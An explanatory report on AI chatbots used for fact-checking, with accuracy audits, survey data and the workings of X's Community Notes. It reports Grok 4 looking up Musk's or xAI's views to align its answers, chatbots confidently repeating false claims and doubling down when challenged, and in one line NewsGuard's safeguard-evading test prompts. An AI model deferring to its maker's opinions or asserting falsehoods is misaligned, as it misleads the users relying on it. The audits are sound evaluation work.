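# Using AI chatbots to check facts: how accurate they are, how far people trust them, and what harm follows

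## What happens when a chatbot is asked whether something is true?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions in conversation. Each combines a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, with instructions, search tools and filters added by a company. People use chatbots for homework, letters and computer code, and also to check facts, by giving them a rumour, a headline or a photograph and asking whether it is true. Journalists and specialist organisations have long done this by hand, as have volunteers on the social network X (formerly Twitter) since 2021, but a chatbot can do it in about a minute.

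In March 2026 a large fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, and pictures of it spread on X. One user asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether a photo of the scene was real, and Grok repeatedly answered that it was AI-generated. Another post had a video of the same fire with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv, and when a user asked about it, Grok confirmed the caption. Both answers were wrong, according to *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The charity's staff matched the video to a clip that the BBC had also used and traced the photo to a street near the station. One case doesn't show how often chatbots fail, but this one is a convenient example of the steps involved.

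Grok's maker, xAI, became part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Gizmodo (2026) reported. It also owns X. Sources from before mid-2026 call it xAI.

### From question to verdict

Companies publish only parts of how a chatbot gets from a question to an answer, and in a real product the steps overlap. But *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a trial of correction notes that a language model wrote for X, includes the step-by-step instructions the model was given for checking a post.

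The chatbot first has to work out what the claim is. It uses the post, its picture or video, the surrounding thread and the user's question to form a statement that evidence could support or contradict. The question may be no more than "is this true?", so the rest has to come from the post. Pictures make this harder because a fake photo and a genuine photo with a false caption call for different evidence. The instructions in the X trial have the model identify who posted the item, look for signs of parody, read the top replies and summarize the context in a sentence or two before it looks for evidence.

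A chatbot's answer depends partly on training done before anyone asks the question. X's help page on Grok describes the usual process. The company trained the model on publicly available material and on data sets that human reviewers had curated. Fine-tuning, a later phase of training, then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer its maker rates as good. The model can judge a claim from this training alone, but the training data does not include a fire that broke out the same week or a user's correction. The ethicist Louis de Diesbach made the point about corrections to the news agency AFP (2025), after Grok wrongly placed a photograph of a girl in Gaza in Yemen. Explaining the mistake to the chatbot changes neither its training data nor its fine-tuning, so the next person to ask may get the same wrong answer.

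Web retrieval is supposed to fill the gap. The chatbot turns the claim into search queries and gives the model passages from the pages it finds to use when answering. In its guide for website owners, Google calls this "grounding" or retrieval-augmented generation. Google also describes a "query fan-out", in which the model writes several related searches at once. For someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might cover the best herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Retrieval does not always happen. On X, Grok itself determines whether to search, and it can search public X posts as well as the web. For the Glasgow video, a search could in principle have returned Scottish news reports, posts repeating the Tel Aviv caption, or both.

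When the passages disagree, the chatbot has to weigh them against each other. In the X trial, the model is told to return sources that refute or confirm the post, with their publication dates, or an empty list if it cannot find enough. In an ordinary chatbot, much of this weighing takes place inside the language model, which receives the question and the passages together and writes an answer that fits them more or less well. Users cannot see the weighing, and a source named in the reply is weak evidence that it was done properly. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, by the fact-checkers at the Australian news agency AAP, describes an example. A user asked whether a picture dated from 2014. Grok answered that it did, that it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq, and that Reuters and "multiple fact-checks" supported this, but the picture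 was from Gaza.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that the model reads before every conversation, applies to all of these steps. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page of documentation for its chatbot Claude, explains that the prompt supplies recent information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic publishes one version, for some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for chats with search turned on, which matter most for checking news.

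Adding a few lines to a chatbot's system prompt can change what it looks up. According to xAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its model Grok 4 had a fault that made it respond to the question "What do you think?" by searching for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject, to align its answer with the company. In response, xAI rewrote the system prompt, adding a line that required answers to come from independent analysis.

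The chatbot gives the user a verdict on the claim (true, false, mixed or no answer), usually with a few sentences of explanation. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected nearly 48,000 verification requests that users made to Grok in January and February 2026, and had another AI model sort the replies into those four groups. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered about and declined to give one on 2%. The groups are not always easy to tell apart. Two people who sorted 100 of the replies by hand agreed on 84% of them, though they agreed on 99% of those that both had marked either "true" or "false". Half the replies arrived within 59 seconds. Only 30% named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred to unnamed reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence.

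### Where people meet the answers

The most familiar setting is a private chat in an app such as ChatGPT or Mistral's Le Chat. The user pastes in a claim or uploads a photo, reads the chatbot's verdict, and can challenge it or ask for sources. Other people don't see the exchange, so they can't correct the chatbot's mistakes.

On X, the same exchange can take place in public. A user who doubts a post replies to it and tags @grok, or the equivalent account of the search company Perplexity, and the bot's answer appears in the thread. Users often want the bot to settle an argument, a role that Mei, Wolfe and colleagues call "truth arbiter" in *Grok in the Wild*. They also found that Grok answered only about 62% of requests in the autumn of 2025, and that half its replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a similarly small audience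 in the spring of 2025, with a median of 44 views. These counts don't include people who see an answer after it is shared outside the thread. Facebook users, for example, passed on Grok's false account of the Gaza photo as a finding in its own right.

AI summaries can reach readers who haven't asked a chatbot anything. They are machine-written answers that appear above the ordinary results in a search engine. Google's version, AI Overviews, retrieves pages through the company's normal ranking systems and links to pages that support the text. Readers can choose whether to check those links.

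Answers about the same image can differ between AI tools and between conversations with the same tool. After a stabbing attack on an English train in November 2025, a fake image of the aftermath circulated online. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* reported that both tools said it showed the attack. When a user then asked Grok why ChatGPT had labelled the image AI-generated, Grok repeated its claim, though it later acknowledged to another user that the image was AI-generated.

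### What fact-checkers and volunteers do

Professional fact-checkers pick a claim, trace where it came from, gather evidence and publish an article or video with a verdict. About 180 outlets have signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, which requires them to disclose their methods, funding, ownership and corrections policy, and to document each check well enough for others to repeat it. In the network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 62% of the organisations that responded had ten or fewer full-time staff. Nearly all publish free of charge. More than half had built AI tools into their work, mostly for research, so the "human" fact-checks that chatbots are compared with may themselves have involved AI. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab, down from a peak of 464 in 2024.

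Fact-checkers need time, and they leave most claims unchecked. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections. They found fact-checks for 63 of them, or 47%. The median check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, and on average 79% of the posts about a rumour appeared before the check was published. They counted only checks that appeared in the first ten Google results and came from outlets with a good credibility rating, so the real coverage may have been somewhat higher.

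Fact-checkers also rarely confirm things. Wack and Warren found that 8% of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". The exception in their data was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and rated 74% of the claims it checked as true. Like Wisconsin Watch, a chatbot takes whatever questions people send it. Fact-checkers who choose their own claims tend to choose doubtful ones, so a reader can infer very little about a claim from the lack of a fact-check.

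Community Notes is X's system of volunteer corrections. A contributor writes a short note with sources, and other contributors rate it. X displays the note under the post only if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful, and the company's staff cannot edit it. The program infers contributors' points of view from their past ratings. Meta, which runs a version of the system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, gives the example of three people who rate notes on football videos. Two of them have always rated the same notes helpful, and the third has always disagreed. If all three like a new note, the third person's vote is the informative one.

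Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core of the arithmetic. The program models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

where μ is a general average, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint. Approval that a shared viewpoint would explain goes into the last term. What remains, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness, and it must reach 0.40 before the note can appear. The method also pulls low-volume scores towards zero, as if each note began with about nine ratings of no help. By Laprevotte's formula, a note whose ratings average 0.6 after these adjustments needs 18 of them to qualify, and one that averages 0.5 needs 36.

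About 9% of notes appear in public, on average 26 hours after the post. Estimates of the delay vary with the period and the posts studied. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 15.3 hours for a post's first helpful note and a mean of 65.7 hours, because a minority of very late notes raises the mean. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 21 hours among posts that somebody had asked Grok about. A displayed note can still disappear until its status locks, two weeks after its author wrote it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30% of the 43,782 notes X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024 later disappeared.

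Contributors may also write notes to defend a post as accurate, but X's rules don't allow these notes to be shown publicly, however highly people rate them. Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear.

### Three kinds of false answer

People use "misinformation" for almost any false statement a chatbot makes, which lumps together problems with different causes and different consequences.

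Random errors don't push users toward any one false belief. In the 2026 war on Iran, users asked Grok about images connected with the deadly strike on a school in Minab. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* found that Grok placed the images in Jakarta in some replies and gave a different explanation in others, so users who got wrong answers were not all misled in the same way.

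A planted falsehood is one that somebody has published, often many times, so that chatbots will pick it up through web retrieval or training. Google's spam policy forbids publishing pages mainly to manipulate its rankings or its AI answers. Repetition can have the same effect without anyone planning it. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

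Skew means errors, omissions or refusals that consistently lean in one direction, so they do not cancel out. It can occur without any glaring falsehood. If Grok 4 had kept looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, its answers on contested subjects could have drifted towards his views for every user at once, while each reply looked reasonable by itself.

One answer isn't enough to tell random errors, planted claims and skew apart. When many people ask the same question, random errors should vary from answer to answer. A planted claim should keep appearing in answers about its subject and trace back to a cluster of pages. Skew should show up across many subjects when a tester asks matched questions from opposing sides. Even a consistent mistake can be unintentional. Grok and Le Chat, which come from different companies, both placed the girl from Gaza in Yemen.

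## Who asks chatbots to check facts, and about what?

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, but pollsters rarely ask whether they use them to check facts, and more often ask about news, health or elections. Researchers can watch people check claims mainly on X, where the requests are public, but X's users are not typical of people who use chatbots elsewhere.

### What people tell pollsters

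For its 2025 Digital News Report, a yearly international survey, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, asked people where they would look if they wanted to check something they suspected was false. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, 9% named AI chatbots, compared with 14% for social media and 38% for a news source they trusted. Younger people were more likely to choose chatbots or social media.

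The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. In 2025 it was 15% among under-25s, as YouGov reported. A third of those who use chatbots for news, or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed, ask them to assess how reliable a source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where people trust the news less.

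Most of these users still get news from other sources. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. Among people who follow the news most intensively, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who look at the news once a day. Many users may therefore have other reports to compare an answer with.

The American figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in August 2026 that they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% said they did so rarely, and 65% said they never did. But Press Gazette reported that the Reuters Institute's 2026 data showed no growth in the US or the UK. Both results can be right, because the institute asked about weekly use and Pew's survey came later.

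For comparison, about 70% of American adults at least sometimes get news through search engines, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true (Wang and Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. In an earlier survey, 60% said they read the summaries and 10% were not sure whether they had (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Someone who checks a rumour on Google may therefore get an AI answer without thinking of it as asking a chatbot, though Google does not show the summaries for some searches about breaking news.

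Health questions are much more common than news questions. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a survey from June 2026, a quarter of American adults have used a chatbot to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 34% have used one for at least one of eight health-related reasons. These included understanding lab results (20%) and deciding whether to see a doctor (15%). Use was highest among younger people (44% of adults under 30, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over), better-educated people (44% of college graduates, compared with 23% of people with no education beyond high school) and richer people. Not all of this is fact-checking in the usual sense, but whether a treatment works is a factual question, and the answer may affect the person's health.

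Fewer people asked chatbots about elections. Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, 8% of US adults said they had asked chatbots for information about the races, mostly about candidates or issues (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

### How many people ask on X

X began letting users tag Grok in replies in March 2025. Over the next six months, the most common message to the chatbot was "@grok is this true?", according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. The largest count of such requests comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, for which Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) looked for every English-language fact-check request to Grok or Perplexity's account on X between February and September 2025. According to Wack and Warren, the latest version of the paper, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests. The February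 version counted 1,671,841 and an earlier one almost 1.4 million, so the total is best treated as about 1.5 million.

In the February version, fact-check requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. This could partly reflect which posts people see on X, so it doesn't by itself show that Republicans' posts were less accurate.

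Bobek and colleagues found a larger share of fact-checking in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in many languages, from March to May 2025. They used an AI model to sort the requests by purpose, and 17.8% asked for verification. Another 36.6% asked for information, such as where a surname comes from, while 12.5% tried to start or settle a debate and 9.9% were jokes. The gap between 17.8% and 7.6% probably comes from differences in definitions, languages and dates. The categories also overlap. For example, "Who is right?" counted as debate, though answering it may require checking a fact.

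In that sample, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, and fewer than 2% asked five times or more. The share who tried it once and gave up is probably smaller than 76.8%, because the sample left out some exchanges, so a frequent user could appear in it only once, and it covered less than three months, right after the feature arrived. Repeat users debated more often (18.6% of their requests, against 10.3% for one-time users) and asked for verification less often (15% against 20.2%).

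Most requests were replies to another person's post. Requests for verification typically came six hours after the post, compared with about 15 minutes for jokes. The median reply from Grok got no likes, reposts or replies, so most exchanges probably informed only the person who asked.

People continued to ask Grok for fact-checks in 2026. Wack and Warren's nearly 48,000 requests are a random 10% sample of replies in January and February that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". That implies about 480,000 such requests, or 8,000 a day, not counting those in other words or languages. In March 2026, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, put the number of X users who ask Grok for a fact-check at tens of thousands a day. Big news events bring more requests. On 28 February, the first day of the war on Iran, posts mentioning Grok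 rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, and many of them asked about events in the Middle East. A few days later, Musk encouraged people to use Grok to check any post.

### Half of the doubted posts were true, according to Grok

To find out how much of what people doubt is true, Wack and Warren excluded posts that had since disappeared and posts that were themselves replies, which left 29,294. Grok gave a clear "true" or "false" verdict on 19,042 of these, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". That share barely changed with a post's popularity and ranged only from 49% for posts about religion and identity to 58% for posts about science and the environment.

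If this is roughly right, people on X doubt true claims about as often as false ones. A reader who dismisses an accurate report is as misinformed as one who believes a hoax, and people may be more prone to dismissing accurate reports. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. A confirmation would help someone who doubts an accurate report, but professional fact-checkers seldom publish confirmations.

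The finding also affects how to test chatbots. The base rate is the share of claims people ask about that are true. With a base rate near one half, a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would be wrong about half the time, yet it would get a perfect score on a test of only false claims.

The 51.4% figure relies on Grok's own verdicts, and Grok makes mistakes. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model with web search judge a sample of the same posts. When it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity is treated as correct and each request is counted separately, the share of true posts is 50.2%, plus or minus about four points. But both models could make the same mistakes, and no human fact-checker checked the posts. Grok's mixed verdicts are also left out. The evidence supports a share of about half, but doesn't show whether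 it is slightly above or below.

Of the requests that Grok answered, 90% were about whether a stated fact was true, 5% about whether an image or video was authentic, and 5% about whether a quotation was genuine. The search probably undercounted questions about the fake and miscaptioned pictures that fact-checkers write about, because someone who doubts a photo is likely to ask "is this real?", which was not among the four search phrases. War and politics were the largest identifiable subjects, with about 15% of the posts each, while health accounted for 2.5%. A simple keyword program sorted the posts and could not place 41% of them.

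### Why Community Notes cannot fill the gap

Community Notes gave these users little help, whether the posts were true or false. Only 3.3% of the posts they asked about displayed a note, and most of those notes appeared hours after a user first asked Grok about the post. About 90% of the posts that Grok judged true had no note, not even a hidden one.

Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was not misleading, more than a quarter of all notes on the posts in the study. X's rules kept all of these notes hidden, a restriction that Wack and Warren found in the program's published code. X stopped giving such notes any status in March 2022, after raters often said that the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed rating them, but they still can't earn the "helpful" status needed for display. X says it plans to change this.

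Wack and Warren suggest testing whether confirming notes should appear if they meet the same standards as critical ones. Of the ratings on confirming notes, 61% were "helpful", compared with 50% for notes that called a post misleading. But volunteers wrote almost as many confirming notes on posts that Grok judged false (1,037) as on posts that it judged true (1,046), and the notes on posts judged false got slightly better ratings. Either Grok was wrong about many of those posts or volunteers often vouch for false ones. Critical notes also have to win agreement from raters with different viewpoints before they appear, and raw ratings don't test for that.

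### Questions that aren't really questions

Some people who ask Grok whether a post is true already have an answer in mind. Wack and Warren used an AI to classify the requests, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question, for example when a user tagged Grok to mock the person who had posted. Removing these requests raised the share of posts judged true only slightly, to 53.2%. Sincerity is hard to judge from a few words. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% as humorous, but they were classifying answers rather than requests.

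The share of sincere questions looks much lower in political arguments. For *‘Grok, is this true?’*, Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues (2026) collected 525 replies in which users called on Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders, in the ten weeks before the general election of May 2025. Three researchers coded each reply for tone and purpose. Only 12.8% were attempts to learn or verify something, and another 6.3% were about polls and election results. The largest group, at 47.2%, was innuendo, meaning questions that seemed neutral but hinted at a criticism. A further 15.8% were moralising, such as asking Grok to name the biggest liar in Portuguese politics, and 14.9% were ideological stereotyping.

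Paisana and colleagues describe a common tactic they call "argumentation by proxy", in which a user words a request so that Grok will make an accusation and the user can avoid responsibility for it. How people used Grok also depended on whose post they were replying to. About a quarter of the replies to André Ventura, leader of the far-right party Chega, sought information, compared with fewer than one in twenty of those to Mariana Mortágua of the Left Bloc. Two-thirds of the replies to the Communist Party were stereotyping.

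The study may undercount sincere questions. One of its examples of innuendo is a user asking which group owns the newspaper a party leader writes for, but a curious voter could ask the same thing. The three coders also agreed about tone less often than the usual standard requires. And the study looked at replies to politicians during a campaign, which are a combative part of X. People may use a chatbot quite differently when they are alone than when they have an opponent and an audience.

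### What X cannot show about private chats

Researchers can't see most chatbot use. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini and only 8% Grok, and some of those Grok users will have used its private app rather than asking it publicly. Nobody outside the companies has a comparable record of what people ask in private.

People probably ask different questions in private chats than on X. On X, the claim usually comes from a stranger's post, and the person asking knows that others can read the exchange. In a private chat, the claim may come from a relative's message, a doctor's letter or the user's own suspicions. Pew found that 18% of American adults had used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about, and few of them would have tagged Grok in public instead. So health may make up far more of private fact-checking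 than the 2.5% of posts it accounts for on X, and the share of privately checked claims that are true could be well above or below half.

People who use chatbots privately can also ask follow-up questions, paste in a whole article or describe their own situation, while most exchanges recorded on X are a short question and a short reply. The X records do not show whether the person who asked believed the answer.

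## How often does a chatbot judge a disputed claim correctly?

In recent audits, chatbots with web search rejected false news claims in about 60% to 75% of their answers. On ordinary posts from X, they agreed with professional fact-checkers a little under 60% of the time, though the fact-checkers didn't agree with one another much more often. Averaging these figures would not give a meaningful error rate, because the testers chose different claims, asked about them in different ways and counted different things as failures.

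### Posts that X users asked about

Renault, Mosleh and Rand came closest to testing chatbots on what people really ask. They had human fact-checkers rate posts that X users had asked Grok or Perplexity to check, then compared those ratings with the bots' verdicts. In the February 2026 version of the paper, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other significantly more often, 64.0% of the time.

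The gap is smaller in a later version, which Wack and Warren describe. Three professional fact-checkers, hired for the purpose, sorted 188 posts into false, uncertain and true. xAI's Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With samples this small, a difference of one or two points means little. Together, the two versions suggest that Grok was somewhere between noticeably worse than a second professional and about as good.

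Agreement of 58% is better than chance, because the scale had three options and random guessing would match a fact-checker only a third of the time. Some of the disagreements may also be mild, with one side answering "uncertain" and the other "false".

A bot could still agree with the fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other if it always gave the majority view. If two of three fact-checkers call a post false and the third calls it uncertain, only one of the three possible pairs of fact-checkers agrees, but a bot that answers "false" agrees with two of the three people.

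Comparing the two bots' verdicts gives a minimum error rate that doesn't depend on human fact-checkers. On posts that both had rated, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time and opposite verdicts, one "true" and the other "false", 13.6% of the time. At least one bot must be wrong whenever the verdicts are opposite, so their average error rate on these posts was at least 6.8%. The real rate is probably a good deal higher, because this minimum leaves out any mistakes the bots shared and any errors in their many milder disagreements.

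The higher agreement that Wack and Warren found between Grok and a Perplexity model covers only the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict. Perplexity could resolve 167 of the posts that received a mixed verdict from Grok, and it judged 100 of them accurate, so Grok may have hedged on many posts it could have confirmed.

Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through its API, which lets programmers query a model without using the consumer product. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. With only 100 posts, this doesn't prove that they were as good as the fact-checkers, but it suggests that some of the public bot's errors come from the product rather than the model's limits. The bot on X may have to judge a story before reporters have looked into it, while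 a researcher who asks the API the same question months later can benefit from everything written since.

Mantzarlis, who tracks these requests for Indicator, thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong across a large number of posts, which makes its verdicts useful for spotting trends. But he strongly advises against trusting it for a single check of fast-moving news or war images.

### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

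NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, has tested chatbots regularly since July 2024, using only false claims. Its analysts pick ten claims circulating online and put each one to every chatbot in three prompts. One prompt is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one is a malicious request meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). A test of ten chatbots therefore produces 300 answers.

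NewsGuard's analysts sort the answers into three groups, which the company defines in its *AI False Claims Monitor*. A debunk refutes the claim. A non-response gives a reply such as "I cannot provide an answer to this question" without refuting the claim. Misinformation repeats the claim, either confidently or with only a caveat urging caution.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten chatbots tested repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the increase to the spread of web search, which led chatbots to answer questions about recent events that they used to decline, sometimes with material from unreliable sites.

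The table also includes two other rounds. The July 2024 figures come from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and the June 2025 figures come from *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025).

| Round | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
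| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

For every 100 prompts, chatbots gave 17 more false answers, 14 more debunks and 31 fewer non-responses in August 2025 than a year earlier. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse it is to be misled than to get no answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that web access and fewer refusals had made chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts.

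Starting the comparison in August 2024 also makes the increase look larger. The chatbots had repeated false claims in 30% of answers in July, so starting a month earlier would have shown a small increase instead of a near doubling. NewsGuard also changes the claims from round to round, so some of the difference between rounds must come from the claims themselves.

The results for single chatbots are even less certain. According to The Decoder, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers in August 2025 and Gemini in 16.67%, while Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated them almost half the time a year later. Each chatbot answers 30 prompts, so Claude repeated false claims in three answers and Gemini in five. The three prompts about each claim are closely related, so a single false story can add ten percentage points to a chatbot's error rate. The sample is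 good enough to separate the best chatbots from the worst, but not to rank those with similar scores.

The most widely repeated claim in the June 2025 round came from that month's war between Israel and Iran. Social media users said that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying into Iran. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots a neutral question about whether the data showed this, and six answered that it did. The Daily Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had carried the story, so a chatbot searching the web would have found it there and not only on obscure propaganda sites. Talbot and Olson checked the claim by examining the flight histories and asking the tracking company, which a chatbot couldn't contact. The company confirmed that no plane from the airline in question had entered Iranian airspace.

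In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of answers, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This rate was lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025, so it's hard to call it a trend. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May 2026, but made the results available only on request.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject. According to its press release for the August 2025 audit, it sells AI companies data on false claims and the reliability of news sources, which they can use to fine-tune their models or build safeguards. It also sells custom tests to AI developers, and NewsGuard (2025) lists advertisers among its customers. A finding that chatbots can't tell good sources from bad ones helps to sell these products, which is a reason to look closely at how NewsGuard selects claims and words its prompts.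 However, other testers have reported similar results. Wack, for example, audited some of the same chatbots with similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

A failure rate of 25% or 35% is hard to interpret unless we know how well people would have done without a chatbot. Most would have used a search engine. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), written for the American broadcaster NPR, compared chatbots with search engines.

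NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, the testers wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a false-premise question, such as why it had happened. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR then scored the 180 answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

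NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began with an accurate yes or no or a direct challenge to the false premise, accurately analysed the premise or its sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and one that did only some was "muddled".

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The testers asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them pointed out that the question was based on a false claim.

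Some of the other answers still contained a useful warning. Asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it; the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation. A careful reader might have become suspicious by then, but someone who read only the beginning would have been misled.

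NPR compared chatbots with search engines only on complete failures. A search failed completely if the only relevant links on the first page of results repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than the four search engines tested: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

The standard was generous to search engines, which passed if they returned one good link, even at the bottom of the page where most people would never click on it. That makes the chatbots' advantage more impressive. But Yandex is a Russian company and many of the stories were Russian propaganda, so including it may have raised the search engines' failure rate. The test also used only 15 stories, all in English and from three governments, so the result may not apply to health rumours or local news.

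Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class got such questions right using an ordinary search engine. He now prefers to start with chatbots or Google's AI Mode when looking for sources outside his field. One advantage is that chatbots read other languages. He has seen cases in which the only debunking of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the chatbot found and summarised it for him.

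AI summaries did worse than chatbots. They debunked the stories in most cases, but they left falsehoods entirely unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, but Bing showed one for fewer than 15, so Bing's poor result is based on few answers. AI summaries may also reach more people than chatbots do, since far more Americans come across them than use chatbots for news.

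A Google spokesperson disputed the scoring, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. Microsoft, which owns Bing, said it encourages users to review sources, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with the company. Removing those summaries fixes the known failures but doesn't show how Bing would handle new false stories.

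### Fresh rumours and fake pictures

The false stories in NPR's test had been circulating for up to seven months, and reporters or fact-checkers had already investigated them. Full Fact tests chatbots at a harder point, just before it publishes its own article on a claim. Since February 2026, its reporters have written a neutral question about each claim they are checking and put it to several models. They ask again after publication to see whether the answers reflect the correction.

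In August 2026, the charity reported that it had found 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from afterwards. Of the 33, 27 were about pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane that Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted as real. Several errors were about real footage from somewhere else. For instance, ChatGPT and all three Gemini models said that a video of a London march in September 2025 showed another march in May 2026.

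Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so the list gives no error rate, but it allows a rough comparison between models that were asked the same questions. Grok was wrong in 23 of the 33 cases, ChatGPT in nine, and the three Gemini models in seven, ten and eleven. In 16 cases, only one of the five models made a major error. Someone who asked two different chatbots would therefore often have seen them disagree, although in other cases both would have given the same wrong answer.

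Publishing a fact-check often helped. All the models that had accepted the Ryanair image corrected themselves afterwards, but two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real. Grok had wrongly attributed a remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected this but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

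OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had used the companies' APIs, which OpenAI said wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This is a serious objection, since a model that can't open a link has to guess from the text around it. It is less clear how the objection applies to ordinary users, since some of them also paste in links.

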